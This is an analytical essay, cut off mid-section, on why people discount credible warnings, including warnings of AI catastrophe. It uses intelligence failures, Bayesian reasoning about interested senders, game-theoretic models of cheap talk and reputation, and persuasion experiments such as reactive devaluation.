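# Why credible warnings of AI catastrophe might be discounted by those who receive them

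## What it means to discount a warning

To discount a warning is to give it less weight than the same content would get from a neutral, competent sender. On 7 March 2024, for example, the US embassy in Moscow warned that "extremists have imminent plans to target large gatherings in Moscow, to include concerts" (RFE/RL, *U.S. Embassy Warns Of 'Imminent' Extremist Attacks In Moscow*) and advised Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. On 19 March President Vladimir Putin called such alerts "outright blackmail" (The Hill, *Putin dismissed US warnings of extremist attacks in Moscow*). Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall on the edge of the city, and Islamic State claimed the attack.

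Historians of intelligence, psychologists and disaster researchers have studied for decades why people disbelieve, play down or set aside warnings that turn out to be right. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Heads of AI companies, some of their staff, outside testers and government bodies have warned that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning deaths on a vast scale or a permanent loss of human control over the systems. Many people who hear these warnings give them little weight. They may be wrong to do so, but they may also be right, since nobody has time to treat every alarm as true.

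A *credible warning* is one that the evidence available at the time gave good reason to take seriously, whether or not the harm then occurred. An *interested sender* gains if the recipient believes the warning, whether or not it is true, such as a locksmith who warns of burglars. A *hostile sender* is an interested sender whose aims the recipient believes are opposed to its own. Putin treated the United States as a hostile sender when he said its alerts were meant to intimidate Russians and destabilise the country, as the Associated Press reported in *US warned Russia of terror attack 2 wks in advance* (2024). *Motive discounting* means discounting a warning because of what the sender seems to want.

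### Four steps between a danger and a response

A warning works only if someone sees the danger, the message reaches a person who can act, and that person judges it and then acts.

The first step can fail even when people are looking hard, and then there is no warning to discount. *The making of an intelligence failure*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, retells the story of a wooden carving of the Great Seal that Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow in 1945. American security staff X-rayed every inch of it and found nothing. It hung in the ambassador's office for seven years while Soviet equipment across the street used it to pick up conversations in the room.

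At the second step, the message may arrive late or in a form the reader cannot use. Lawfare treats both failures as separate from errors in the analysis. The message may also go unread. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) recalled that as a low-level staff member of the US National Security Council, he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work; presidents have less time than he did.

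Discounting happens at the third step, when the recipient has the message and decides how much to believe it. Acting on the warning is a separate, fourth step. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver a warning, and Washington declassified intelligence unusually quickly. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* counts the warning as a success but argues that the policy response matched neither its clarity nor its urgency. That criticism may be a little harsh. Policymakers believed the warning and used the intelligence to rally allies and press Russia to call off its troops, but they could not prevent the invasion.

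These failures look alike from outside. An investigator who arrives after the harm finds that the danger was real, that some sign of it was on file, and that nobody acted to protect against it. James Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, takes from Betts's work the proposition that accurate signals will always be in the pipeline before a significant intelligence failure. Critics can therefore say "they were warned" after almost any disaster, even if nobody at the time understood the sign as a warning. In the case of COVID-19, US agencies could point to repeated warnings about a pandemic starting in Asia and to explicit ones about this virus, and could conclude that policy had failed rather than intelligence. The LBJ School's *Intelligence Lessons From COVID* grants that this defence may be accurate, but objects that it does not help anyone find where the breakdown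 occurred.

People most often confuse disbelieving a warning with believing it but not acting. Many outside experts who give warnings are content to be "heard and understood" and do not press for anyone to adopt or prioritise their advice, according to PeaceLab's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020). One of the scientists it quotes, Jonathan Ball, wondered afterwards whether he and his colleagues should have gone on BBC News and told viewers to be petrified. Recipients also delay acting. In a passage reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling listed among the causes of surprise people's failure to act "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late.

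How sure recipients need to be before they act depends partly on what a precaution costs and how much loss it would prevent. On a simple expected-cost view, a precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* is worth taking once the probability of the event exceeds *C*/*L*. If the cost is 1 million and the loss is 100 million, the threshold is one percent. A minister can therefore think an attack very unlikely and still have good reason to close the concert halls, while another is convinced it will happen but has no measure available that would help. Inaction is therefore only weak evidence that a recipient disbelieved the warning. (The Associated Press found little sign that Russia acted on the American alert, but officials could have scorned it in public while quietly searching.) Better evidence may persuade a recipient who doubts the warning, but it will do very little to change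 the response of one who already believes it and finds acting too expensive.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whether recipients discount too much is a question about many warnings at once, and for that it helps to sort warnings against events.

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No one warned** | Miss | Correct silence |

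A *false alarm* is a warning of an event that does not happen, and a *miss* is an event that happens without a warning. The table also works for recipients if "someone warned" is replaced with "the recipient took the danger seriously". The Moscow attack was then a hit for the embassy and a miss for Putin, judging by his public remarks.

The *base rate* is how often the event happens in comparable situations, before anyone considers a warning. It does a great deal to decide how the top row fills up. Imagine a watchman who calls out before every attack and also calls out in one quiet week out of ten. If attacks come in one week in a hundred, then a hundred weeks bring one hit and about ten false alarms. A listener who shrugs at each call will be right roughly ten times out of eleven, although the watchman has never missed an attack. Whether shrugging is wise is another matter, since the eleventh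 time may cost more than the other ten calls put together. (How much a single call should shift the listener's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the call is with and without a real attack.)

Real warnings do not always fit neatly into one cell. The embassy's alert covered 48 hours. On its own terms it was a false alarm by 10 March, but after the attack on 22 March it looked like one of the more precise public warnings of recent years. Its classification depends on how long the scorer waits for the event. A warning can become a false alarm only if it has a deadline, and a short deadline can make it one within days.

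A warning can also prove false because it worked. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim on the case where analysts predict a war and the attacker, having lost surprise, calls it off. The analysts then look foolish even though they did their job well. The outcome alone therefore cannot show whether a warning in the false-alarm cell was a plain error, a reasonable warning about something that could easily have happened, or a warning that prevented the event it predicted.

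### Signals, noise and the view from afterwards

The standard study of a missed warning is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), on the Japanese attack of December 1941. Wohlstetter found that American officials had ample information. "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy," she wrote, as quoted in the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*. Her explanation was that before the event, *signals*, the evidence of the real danger, look the same as *noise*, the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around them.

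In 1941, Washington also received reports of threats to Siberia, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal, according to a History News Network article that applies Wohlstetter's analysis to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Japan attacked the Indies and the Philippines as well as Hawaii, but not Siberia or Panama. An official who decided to stop discounting warnings and act on the most frequent one would have sent reinforcements to the canal.

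Noise does not fully excuse the failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2016) reexamined the case using a model that updates the probabilities of different attacks as evidence comes in. They concluded that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misread. The probability of any particular attack stayed fairly low, but the stakes were high enough that the reasoning might still have been useful to decision makers. This qualifies Wohlstetter's account, though Blum and Paté-Cornell were working some seventy years later and already knew which silence mattered.

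Hindsight also distorts the record by selecting which warnings people remember. Someone compiling a book of ignored prophets starts from disasters and searches backwards for people who foresaw them. Given enough people predicting enough things, somebody always did. The compiler never looks at the predictions that came to nothing, so readers cannot learn from the book how often it would have been right to believe a warning of that kind. Betts repeats a story about a man who retired from the research department of the British Foreign Office after serving from 1903 to 1950. Every year, he reputedly said, worriers came to him with awful predictions of war, and every year he denied it: "I was only wrong twice." Counting one forecast a year, he was right about 96 percent of the time, but he missed both world wars. A chapter on the ignored prophets of 1914 and 1939 would be accurate but would leave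 out all the years in which he was right.

Successful warnings are forgotten too. Cynthia Grabo, a long-serving US warning analyst, observed in *Warning Intelligence* that the public knows the field by disasters such as Pearl Harbor, while successes can pass unnoticed even inside government, because it is rarely possible to prove that a forecast averted anything. *Book Review* (2008), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money about a later work by Betts, argues that most people would never have noticed if the authorities had arrested Mohamed Atta and the other 9/11 hijackers months before the attacks. Forgotten successes make warners look less useful than they are, but forgotten false alarms make them look more reliable, and nobody knows the size of either effect well enough to calculate the net effect.

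Evidence that recipients discount warnings too heavily would require a complete record of comparable warnings, including those that turned out to be wrong, and of what recipients did about each. Such records exist for some kinds of hazard, but those for wars and pandemics are short and incomplete.

### Betts on why failures persist

Betts's 1978 article is the classic argument against expecting much from attempts to repair the steps at which warnings fail. He argues that evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow one failure decay before the next. He attributes the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders and much less to analysts who overlooked data. Authorities, he writes, "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", which places the failure at the third step and makes intelligence failure inseparable from policy failure.

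Betts's deeper point is that many of the errors come in opposed pairs. A US Senate committee found that decision makers had contributed to the intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 by fixing on the latest raw reports and neglecting finished analysis. When Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, much of the failure came from the opposite mistake. Officials had disregarded warning indicators because finished analysis played down the chance of war. A rule against either mistake encourages the other. Betts also notes that the United States already had a counterpart to each reform proposed for Israeli intelligence after 1973, yet it too had failed to foresee the war.

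Guaranteeing every view a strong advocate does not solve the problem either. Betts points out that this strengthens mistaken arguments along with sound ones, and that leaders who are not experts have difficulty judging between experts who disagree. He also doubts worst-case analysis as a remedy. In terms of the table, it lowers the threshold for raising an alarm, which reduces misses but increases false alarms.

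Some failures are inevitable over a long run of warnings, but this does not mean that any particular failure is unavoidable or that the failure rate is fixed. According to the CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts advises policymakers to set priorities and take the mature and realistic stance that there will be an occasional disaster.

### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

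The advice to accept an occasional disaster is sensible for a state that will survive the disaster and can learn from it. If the gravest warnings about AI are correct, the first failure to heed one might leave nobody able to learn from it. That makes wrongly discounting such a warning more harmful, but it does not show that the warning is true. Three features of the subject make its truth unusually hard to judge.

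No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the warnings describe, so there is no ordinary base rate, and people rely on comparisons instead. They might compare AI to new technologies in general, almost none of which came near to ending civilisation, or to humans, and think of what happened to other species once humans became more capable than they were. These comparisons give very different starting points, and no neutral procedure exists for choosing between them. The lack of a catastrophe so far is some evidence about the systems in use today, but weaker evidence about more capable ones that nobody has built. It is weaker still as evidence about extinction, since anyone alive to check will find that extinction has not happened.

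Warnings about AI also lack an agreed date. They tend to be tied to a level of capability, and the people who issue them disagree about when it will arrive. Without a time window, nobody can say when a warning has proved false or what would confirm it early enough to be useful. If companies and governments take precautions and nothing terrible happens, the outcome will be classed as a false alarm, and believers will credit the precautions while sceptics conclude that there was no danger. The warnings also differ about what to fear, from engineered pathogens to systems that escape human control. This leaves recipients with something like the 1941 list of possible Japanese targets, which included Panama and Siberia.

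The third difficulty is that the people giving a warning may have a stake in it. The US embassy had no part in the plot it described, but many of the people who know AI systems best are building and selling them. It is unclear how this interest would bias their warnings, because talk of danger could frighten customers away or advertise how powerful the product is. Dismissing everything they say would mean ignoring much of the best-informed testimony available, but a recipient who believes them has to explain why people that worried keep building the systems.

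## How much a warning from an interested sender should count

When a sender gains from a warning, recipients have a reason to give it less weight. How much less depends on what the sender would have said without any danger. A contractor who sells flood walls has a motive to warn of floods, but if he often keeps quiet about sound dams, his warning is still some evidence of danger.

### The arithmetic of a warning

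Bayes's rule gives the belief a person should hold after new evidence, starting from the belief they held before it, known as the *prior*. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the warning if the danger is real, divided by its chance if it is not.

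The mayor of a town below an old dam thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the dam will fail this year, or odds of 1 to 49. A state inspector with nothing to gain would warn with probability 0.9 if the dam were about to fail and 0.1 if it were sound. His warning is therefore nine times as likely if the dam is about to fail, and it raises the odds to 9 to 49, or about 15.5 percent. A contractor who does have something to gain would also warn with probability 0.9 if the dam were about to fail, but with probability 0.6 if it were sound. His warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so it should raise the mayor's belief to only about 3 percent.

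A property speculator wants to buy houses in the valley cheaply. If the dam is sound, he will try to frighten the owners into selling, but if it is about to fail, he does not want the houses and mostly keeps quiet. His warning has a likelihood ratio of one third, meaning he is a third as likely to give it when the dam is about to fail as when it is sound, so the mayor should be less worried after hearing it.

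| Sender | Chance of warning if the dam will fail | Chance of warning if it is sound | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Contractor | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Speculator | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 12.5% |

The last column matters because silence is also evidence if the sender was in a position to warn. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) sets out the general rule that a rational recipient's belief, averaged over everything a sender might say, must equal the belief they started with. If a warning raises it, silence has to lower it. The contractor's silence divides the odds of failure by four, while his warning multiplies them by only one and a half. The speculator's silence should alarm the mayor considerably.

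### Biased senders and contrary ones

People tend to confuse the contractor's kind of motive with the speculator's. Self-interest like the contractor's should move belief back towards the prior. Belief should fall below the prior only if the sender is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, and hostility alone does not make that so. A speculator who spread alarm every year, whatever the state of the dam, would have a ratio of 1, and the mayor could simply ignore him. Putin would have had good reason to worry less after the American alert of March 2024 only if Washington had been more likely to issue it when no attack was coming than when one was.

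*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares philosophers' models of unreliable sources. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source either reports the truth or answers at random, so at worst its report leaves belief unchanged. Olsson and Angere's model also allows for sources whose word is evidence of the opposite, such as a used-car dealer who recommends one car over another. The paper's experiments suggest that people readily treat disreputable sources this way.

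Treating an interested sender's claim as evidence for the opposite is often a mistake. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) gives the example of a politician who keeps defending his party's policies although listeners know that they were disasters. A listener who concluded that he always gets things wrong would expect him to condemn the party's next policy if it succeeded, but he would praise that one too. Because he is biased rather than reliably wrong, his praise carries little information about whether a policy worked.

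In Young and de‐Wit's model, an impartial expert's claims follow the truth, an impartial non-expert's claims are random, and a fully biased source says whatever suits its side. The model also explains the force of a *statement against interest*, one that harms whoever makes it. Suppose the dam's owner, who would have to pay for repairs, suppresses half the warnings that an impartial inspector would give. He then warns with probability 0.45 if the dam is about to fail and 0.05 if it is sound, and the ratio is still 9. His bias makes his warnings rarer but no weaker as evidence, and the mayor should discount his reassurances instead.

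### When the motive changes the decision

Whether the sender's motive should change the mayor's decision depends on the threshold *C*/*L*, the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Suppose a flood would cause a loss of 100, a siren and someone to sound it cost 1, and moving everyone to higher ground for the season costs 10. Assume that either precaution would prevent the whole loss. The mayor should then install the siren if the probability of a flood is above 1 percent, and move people if it is above 10 percent.

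If the siren is the only option, the contractor's motive shouldn't affect the mayor's decision. His warning raises her estimate of the risk to 3 percent, and the inspector's would raise it to 15.5 percent. Both are well above the threshold for buying the siren, and she should have bought it already at 2 percent, before anyone warned her. An official who refuses a cheap precaution because the person recommending it has something to sell is making a mistake, even if the suspicion is fair.

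If the mayor is deciding whether to move the town, the answer depends on the motive of the person giving the warning. The inspector's warning justifies the move, but the contractor's does not. A mayor who hears only the contractor and stays put has discounted the warning correctly, even if the dam later fails.

The speculator's warning, by contrast, lowers the mayor's estimate below 1 percent, which would justify cancelling the siren. That is a risky decision to base on a guess about someone's character. If she has misread him and he is merely biased, like the contractor, the correct estimate is 3 percent, and cancelling saves her 1 but adds an expected loss of 3.

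### Cheap talk

These ratios hold only if each sender's habits are fixed, but senders adapt to their audience. Little's argument starts with a sender who always wants the same response and can say anything without penalty. Such a sender will say whatever is most persuasive. A recipient who knows this learns nothing from the message, so eventually no message persuades. By that logic the contractor should warn every year, and his ratio should fall from 1.5 to 1. If he sometimes holds back, something must be restraining him, perhaps a conscience or a reputation he wants to keep. Judging an interested sender therefore depends largely on finding out what restrains him and how strongly.

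Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that bind nobody and that cannot be checked. The recipient can still learn from cheap talk if he and the sender share enough interests. In Little's simplest version, the sender puts weight *b* on getting his way and 1 − *b* on the recipient making the right choice. When there is no danger, a successful lie earns him *b* and the truth earns him 1 − *b*, so he gains nothing by lying as long as *b* is no more than one half. A contractor who lives below the dam himself, and would pay his share of a useless wall, might meet that condition.

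*Cheap Talk*, an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on game theory, covers the two extremes. If both sides want exactly the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk helps neither side more than meaningless messages would. This second result makes the speculator's ratio of one third look fragile. If house owners took his warnings as good news, the warnings would keep prices up and he would stop giving them. A recipient can treat a warning as evidence against what it says only while the sender doesn't realise this or is really addressing somebody else.

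*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the sender's interests only partly match the receiver's, the sender ends up reporting only a range that contains the truth. Suppose a town's engineer measures a danger on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the mayor wants to spend exactly that amount on protection. The engineer is more cautious and always wants the mayor to spend 10 more. Exact reports cannot last, because an engineer who measured 40 would report 50, the mayor would learn to subtract 10, and the engineer would start reporting 60.

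Two words can work, though, if "low" means a danger below 30 and "high" means one above it. The mayor then spends the middle of the range she is told, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". At a danger of exactly 30, the engineer would like her to spend 40, which is 25 away from either figure, so he has no preference between the words. Below 30 he prefers "low" and above it he prefers "high", so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted her to spend 25 more than she would like, rather than 10, even this two-word code would fail. A vague warning may therefore be the most that a mildly interested sender can credibly give, and isn't necessarily evasive.

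### How senders earn and spend credibility

Most warners speak more than once, which gives even a selfish one a reason to be accurate. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models recipients who do not know a sender's motives and can learn about them only from what the sender does. The sender benefits from providing accurate and valuable information for a while, and may at some point benefit from exploiting the trust this builds. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe this pattern as typical of such models, with senders building trust early and later destroying it by exploiting it.

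Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give the example of a board that fills the same post five times. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. A more able one is worth 1 if he serves the board's aims and 0 if he follows his own, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its aims. For a single term the board would choose the safe candidate, but over five terms it hires the more able one for at least the first four. He behaves well for the first three terms whatever his aims. If his aims differ from the board's, he betrays it half the time in the fourth term, and always in the fifth if he still has the job.

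After four faultless terms, the board's confidence that the candidate is loyal has risen only from one third to one half. The first three terms taught the board nothing, because a disloyal candidate would have behaved just as well. Similarly, a record of accurate warnings is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest sender would have acted differently, so a long run of accurate minor warnings is weak support for a warning that would make the sender rich.

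Honest mistakes also make it harder to judge a sender by his record. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to senders whose own information is unreliable, and found that a dishonest sender can mislead the public repeatedly without anyone becoming certain that he is dishonest. Suppose the mayor thinks a new adviser is equally likely to behave like the inspector or like the contractor. After one false alarm, she should raise her estimate that he is like the contractor from 50 to about 86 percent. The false alarm is strong evidence but not proof, since inspectors raise false alarms too.

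Suspicion also changes what honest people are willing to say. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who shares the decision maker's goals but whom the decision maker suspects of always favouring one option. If a biased adviser would always warn, giving a warning makes any adviser look more biased, even when the danger turns out to be real. An honest adviser who expects to be needed again may therefore keep quiet about a real danger to protect her later influence. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

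Judging advisers' motives disciplines the biased ones and helps to sort them from the honest ones. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost warnings depends on the numbers, so Morris does not conclude that recipients should stop judging motives. But a recipient known for punishing alarmists should be careful about taking silence as reassurance, because some honest people who saw a danger will have kept quiet.

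### Costly signals and checkable evidence

A *costly signal* is an act that backs a message and would not be worthwhile for a sender who did not believe the message. In Little's model, convincing the recipient is worth 1 to the sender. The signal separates sincere senders from insincere ones if it costs the sincere ones less than 1 and the insincere ones more than 1.

The cost of a warning makes it more credible only if that cost depends on what the sender knows. If the contractor buys a month of newspaper advertisements about the dam, he pays the same whether or not the dam is sound, and he may recover the money in sales. If he instead offers to build the wall at his own expense and be paid only if water reaches it, the offer is attractive to him if he expects a flood and ruinous if he doesn't. Say he would make that offer half the time if the dam were about to fail and one time in twenty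 if it were sound. That ratio of 10 would raise the mayor's estimate of the chance that the dam will fail from 2 percent to about 17 percent, slightly more than the inspector's word would.

Costly signals have two weaknesses. The first, which Little points out, is that recipients need not interpret the signal as intended, and if none of them will, senders have no reason to send it. The second is that the signal shows only that the sender believes the warning. An engineer who resigns over a dam, or an employee who leaves an AI company to warn about its systems, gives good evidence of sincerity but very little evidence that the warning is correct.

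Evidence that the recipient can check makes the sender's motive largely irrelevant. If the contractor produces photographs of cracks that the mayor can go and inspect, it hardly matters what the contractor sells. If he produces none, that is informative too. In Little's example, a sender cannot lie but can stay silent, and the sender's information is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If only senders above one half disclosed, the recipient would put the silent ones at one quarter on average. Anyone between one quarter and one half would then do better by disclosing, which lowers the average for those still silent, and so on until everyone discloses. In practice, secrecy laws or commercial confidentiality may stop a sender from disclosing its evidence, and its silence is then less informative.

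### When a second warning adds something

After the contractor's warning, the mayor's estimate is 3 percent. If a second wall-builder would speak up in exactly the same circumstances as the first, for the same commercial reasons, his warning has a ratio of 1 once she has heard the other, and her estimate stays at 3 percent. Even if the two decide independently, his warning has a ratio of 1.5 and raises her estimate only to 4.4 percent. It would take six such contractors, all deciding independently, to outweigh one inspector.

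If the inspector warns her instead, she multiplies her prior odds by the ratio of 9 and gets a probability of about 22 percent. That is above the threshold for moving the town, while the contractor's warning left her well below it.

The multiplication is valid only if the sources are independent, which *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines as each source responding to the fact it reports on, unaffected by what the other sources report. Having different employers does not guarantee this. Even an honest inspector would add nothing if he had only read the contractor's brochure, while two rival contractors who had each drilled their own samples might add quite a lot.

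This gives a distrustful recipient a better option than believing or dismissing the warning. At a 3 percent chance of a flood, the mayor would not move the town, and her expected loss is about 3. If she could consult the inspector first and move people only if he warned, her expected loss, counting both unnecessary moves and missed floods, would fall to about 1.5. The contractor's suspect warning made consulting the inspector worth up to 1.4.

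### When the starting point is in dispute

The mayor's starting estimate was 2 percent, but suppose one councillor starts at 0.1 percent and another at 20. The inspector's warning would raise their estimates to 0.9 and 69 percent, and the contractor's would raise them to 0.15 and 27. Neither councillor's decision about moving the town would depend on who gave the warning. The source would change the decision only for people who started between about 1.2 and 6.9 percent. Two people who seem to be arguing about the contractor's honesty may therefore disagree about how dangerous the dam was before any warning.

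A recipient's initial estimate of the danger also affects how reliable they judge the sender to be. *Knowledge through social networks* describes two ways to gauge an unknown source: assume that it is moderately reliable, or judge it by how plausible its claim is. The Bovens and Hartmann model takes the second approach. The inspector's figures of 0.9 and 0.1 follow from that model if he has an 80 percent chance of being reliable and a 20 percent chance of deciding by coin toss. When he warns of something the mayor thinks only 2 percent likely, her confidence that he is reliable should fall from 80 percent to about 14 percent. A councillor who thought the dam equally likely to fail or hold would keep his confidence at 80 percent after the same warning.

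The mayor could easily count the implausibility of the inspector's warning twice. The warning should still leave her at 15.5 percent, because the calculation already allows for the coin. If she first lowers her rating of him for saying something implausible, and then uses that rating to judge the same warning, she ends up at 2.6 percent. She should use the lower rating for his next warning about some other danger, until somebody finds out whether he was right about this one.

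The method is hard to apply to warnings of AI catastrophe at each of these points. Without a base rate the prior is a guess, and so are the likelihood ratios, since nobody has a record of how often AI companies warn of catastrophes that are not coming. The cost-loss rule doesn't solve the problem, because if the loss is the end of civilisation, the rule justifies almost any precaution at almost any probability, and an interested sender has as much reason to exaggerate the loss as the odds. People with very different priors can still discuss what a company would have said if it thought its systems were safe. If they agree on that, they agree on how far its warning should shift each of their estimates, though their final estimates will still differ.

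A more ambitious fix is to learn how reliable each sender is by scoring its consistency, the accuracy of its predictions and its agreement with other sources. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) argues that this can fail when a sender is determined to keep its audience, because the sender can attack rival sources and whoever supports them. A mayor who accepts the dam owner's claim that every inspector is corrupt will give inspectors' warnings a ratio of 1, so no number of inspectors will change her mind.

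## How people judge a warner's motives

The mayor in the dam example knew how often each sender would warn when there was a danger and when there wasn't. Real listeners don't have those figures, so they guess by asking why the speaker is warning them. Psychologists study these guesses by keeping a message the same and changing what the audience knows about its sender.

A social psychology textbook from Macmillan describes an experiment that Walster and Festinger ran in 1962. Participants heard a recording that they believed was a live conversation between two graduate students in the next room. Those who believed the students didn't know anyone was listening moved further towards the students' opinions than those who believed the students knew. Everyone heard the same speakers say the same words, so the likely reason is that people trust a speaker more when he cannot be trying to persuade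 them.

### Arguing against one's own interest

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) tested how persuasive speakers are when they have an obvious stake in the issue. Students read a newspaper interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued for giving the courts either more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

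Listeners seem to infer why a speaker made a statement. If self-interest is enough to explain it, they don't need to assume that the facts prompted it. But when the statement goes against the speaker's interests, the facts are the most likely remaining explanation.

The result has held up fairly well. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) lists nine studies, the earliest from 1942, in which speakers who took an unexpected position generally seemed more honest and persuaded more people. One exception was a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, in which a speaker who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as one they knew nothing about.

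Most of these studies compared a speaker who argued against his own interest with one who argued for it. A later experiment added a neutral speaker. He and the speaker who argued against his interest were both more persuasive than the one who argued for it, with no significant difference between the two. This is close to the result of the dam calculation, in which the owner's warning deserved the same weight as the inspector's.

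All this depends on listeners knowing which position would serve the speaker. The students already knew what a criminal would want from the courts. But listeners disagree about whether a warning helps or hurts an AI company, so the same warning can seem more credible to some of them and less credible to others.

### Unable to see the truth, or unwilling to tell it

A listener can suspect a speaker of two different faults. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) separated them using a story about a small town in the American West. The town's main company could change its waste disposal drastically, at the risk of financial trouble, or gradually, at the risk of permanently polluting a river. Participants, who started out neutral, read part of a speech in which a lawyer running for mayor argued for the drastic option.

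Some participants learned that the lawyer had past ties to either industry or environmental groups. Ties to environmental groups suggested a *knowledge bias*, meaning that he believed what he said but had a distorted view of the facts. Others learned that he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. The second audience suggested a *reporting bias*, meaning that he might be saying what his listeners wanted to hear, whatever he believed himself.

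The speech was less persuasive when participants suspected a knowledge bias or a reporting bias than when the lawyer defied their expectations. Participants who suspected a knowledge bias still considered him sincere, unlike those who suspected a reporting bias, but believing that he meant what he said was not enough to make them accept it.

Resigning from an AI company helps counter the suspicion of reporting bias, but not the suspicion that AI researchers have talked one another into their fears. Evidence from people with different training and different friends would do more to counter the second suspicion.

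Wood then put the knowledge bias to a harder test, with 288 female students who already disagreed with the speaker. Some read that a student called Jim was for unlimited free speech, some that he was against it, and some read nothing about his views. All then read his arguments about whether to restrict pornography on campus. The students rated Jim as more biased and less objective when his position matched his known views than when it did not. The effect on their own opinions was only marginally significant, and Wood gives opposite directions for it in the results section and the discussion. The experiment is decent evidence that people notice a possible bias, but it doesn't reliably show how much noticing it affects their opinions.

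Students who read Jim arguing for the unexpected position remembered fewer of his arguments. Wood's explanation is that they had good reason to think him unbiased, so they felt less need to study his case. An earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken found the reverse when the topics were closer to students' lives, such as their job prospects. If Wood is right that the topics explain the different results, a warning that goes against the warner's own interests may get too little scrutiny from people who don't much care about the subject.

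### The same proposal from an opponent

People can judge the same text differently when they think it comes from an opponent. In the late 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their co-workers asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear arms. Among those told that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, 90 percent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 percent among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 percent among those told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The 36-point gap between the analysts and Gorbachev is a better measure of discounting than the 46-point gap between Reagan and Gorbachev, because the analysts come closest to a neutral source.

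Ross and Stillinger called this *reactive devaluation*. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found it among people living through the conflict. Israeli Jews liked an actual Israeli peace plan less when they believed that Palestinians had written it. Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish "hawks" also thought that a proposal from their own dovish government was relatively bad for their people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not. The hawks were evidently judging whose side the government was on, and did not assume it was on theirs just because it was Israeli.

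An opponent's reaction alone can change how people judge a proposal. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession Israel had offered, and their opinion of the concession depended on whether the report said the other side had accepted or rejected it.

These reactions may not all be irrational. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) argues that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is reasonable evidence. A pedestrian in the 1980s did not know how many missiles the Soviets had, and Gorbachev might have supported the cuts because he knew something about the balance of forces that made them a good deal for Moscow. The experiments show that people mark down an opponent's proposals, but not that they do so too much, because there is no correct answer to compare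 theirs with.

Discounting a message because it comes from an adversary is harder to excuse when the message is a warning than when it is a treaty proposal. Under a treaty, one side's gain may be the other's loss. A warning that gunmen will attack a concert hall is a factual claim, and the sender's hostility alone is no reason to believe the opposite. People may still carry the habit over from bargaining, but that is an inference from studies of proposals. Ross also helped write much of this work, so it has less independent support than the number of experiments suggests.

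### Trusting too much in the laboratory

So far people look suspicious, perhaps excessively so. Economists who put the same question to the test with money find almost the opposite.

In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) experimentally tested Crawford and Sobel's theory of advice from a sender whose interests partly differ from the receiver's. The theory predicts exactly how much information the sender's messages can convey, which provides a benchmark that the persuasion studies lack. Senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers relied more on their messages, than the theory predicts.

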